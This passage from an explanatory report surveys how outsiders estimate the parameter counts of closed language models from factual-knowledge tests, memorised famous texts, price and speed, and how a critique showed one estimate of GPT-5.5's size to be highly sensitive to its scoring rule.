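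The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including many about researchers who share a name. They also found that the code did not score the models the way the paper described.

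That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models often guess, so their scores on the hard tiers fell below zero, but the code raised them to zero. This made small models look better and flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, each extra point implies a larger increase in size, which inflated the estimates for the best models. After removing this floor and the flagged questions, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They don't consider that figure reliable either, and take the change as evidence of how sensitive the method is.

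Li agreed in a reply to the post, writing that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models, and that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The July revision removes the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant. It also shows how much the scoring rule matters for GPT-5.5:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | R² on open models | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
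|---|---|---|---|
| None | None occur | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| Half a point | Raised to zero | 0.935 | 4.6 trillion |
| Half a point | Kept | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| One point | Raised to zero | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| One point | Kept | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |

The first and third rules fit the open models almost equally well, but one gives an estimate more than twice as large as the other. A good fit on models of known size therefore doesn't show which estimate is right for a model that may be larger than all of them. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between companies. Without a penalty, the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, is four times as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point and the floor, both estimates are about 1.2 trillion parameters.

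Li's more general findings held up better. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size, that scores don't improve over time at a fixed size, and that total parameter count predicts scores better than active parameter count. They note that the last result looks stronger than it is, partly because the active parameter counts cover a narrow range.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. An outsider gives the model fragments of books such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checks how often it predicts the next word correctly. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size. The estimate depends less on whether a developer's data happened to mention a particular bridge or researcher, but it still assumes that developers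 trained on the famous texts to a similar extent. The fit on 19 open dense models was close (R² = 0.95), and the method gave correct lower bounds for all 16 mixture-of-experts models tested, though a correct lower bound can be far below the true size.

### Estimates from price and speed

Before these methods, outsiders mostly estimated a model's size from its price and response speed. A larger model needs more memory and computation, so it should cost more and run more slowly on the same hardware. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates, including those by the research group Epoch AI, at a factor of two or more, and concedes that fact-based estimates are more uncertain.

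The prices of open models follow their sizes only loosely. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) lists the prices below, which the hosting company Fireworks charged per million output tokens in June 2025. The last column gives the size an outsider would infer by assuming that every model has the same price per parameter as Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Price | Inferred size |
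|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | $0.90 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | $3.00 | 233 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | $0.88 | 68 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | $8.00 | 622 billion |

The estimate for DeepSeek R1 is close to the model's total parameter count, but probably by luck. The estimate for Qwen is about three times the model's active parameter count and less than a third of its total.

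Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, also found no simple relationship between price and either total or active parameters. Many hosts set their prices close to a model's official price, so comparing hosts' prices may reveal little about what the model costs to run. Speed varies more. Choosing among hosts raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% over the developer's own service. Estimates of size based on speed could therefore differ by almost a factor of two for the same model.

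For closed models, the profit margin and the amount of computation per answer are also unknown. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $180 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro and $30 for GPT-5.5, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). The two models' scores on Li's test differ by less than one percentage point. The higher price may pay for more computation on each question rather than more parameters.

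Of the three approaches, the factual test is the cheapest way to get a rough figure for total parameters. If each answer took 200 tokens, all 1,400 questions would cost about $8 in output tokens at GPT-5.5's price. Price and speed are free to look up and depend more on active parameters, so it could be useful to combine the two kinds of estimate. A model that answers many of the questions correctly but is fast and cheap to run is probably a mixture of experts.

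### What queries have not revealed

The factual test can also suggest whether two models share weights. Different models usually make different mistakes about obscure facts, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions that both got wrong, compared with an average of about 2% for models from different companies. Li takes this as a sign that they use the same weights. Many of the comparisons rest on a few dozen shared errors or fewer, so they can suggest a relationship but not prove it.

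In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues listed width, depth and number of parameters as the attributes that query methods had recovered from production language models. Researchers have also learned details of the last layer and the logits. But no published query method appears to have recovered a large language model's optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, number of attention heads or number of experts.

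Kennen learned to predict optimizers and batch sizes from 5,000 small digit classifiers, whereas Li had only 93 language models to calibrate estimates of a single attribute. The developers of these language models had trained them on different data with different methods, so a metamodel would have trouble separating the effect of an attribute such as batch size from the effects of everything else that varied.
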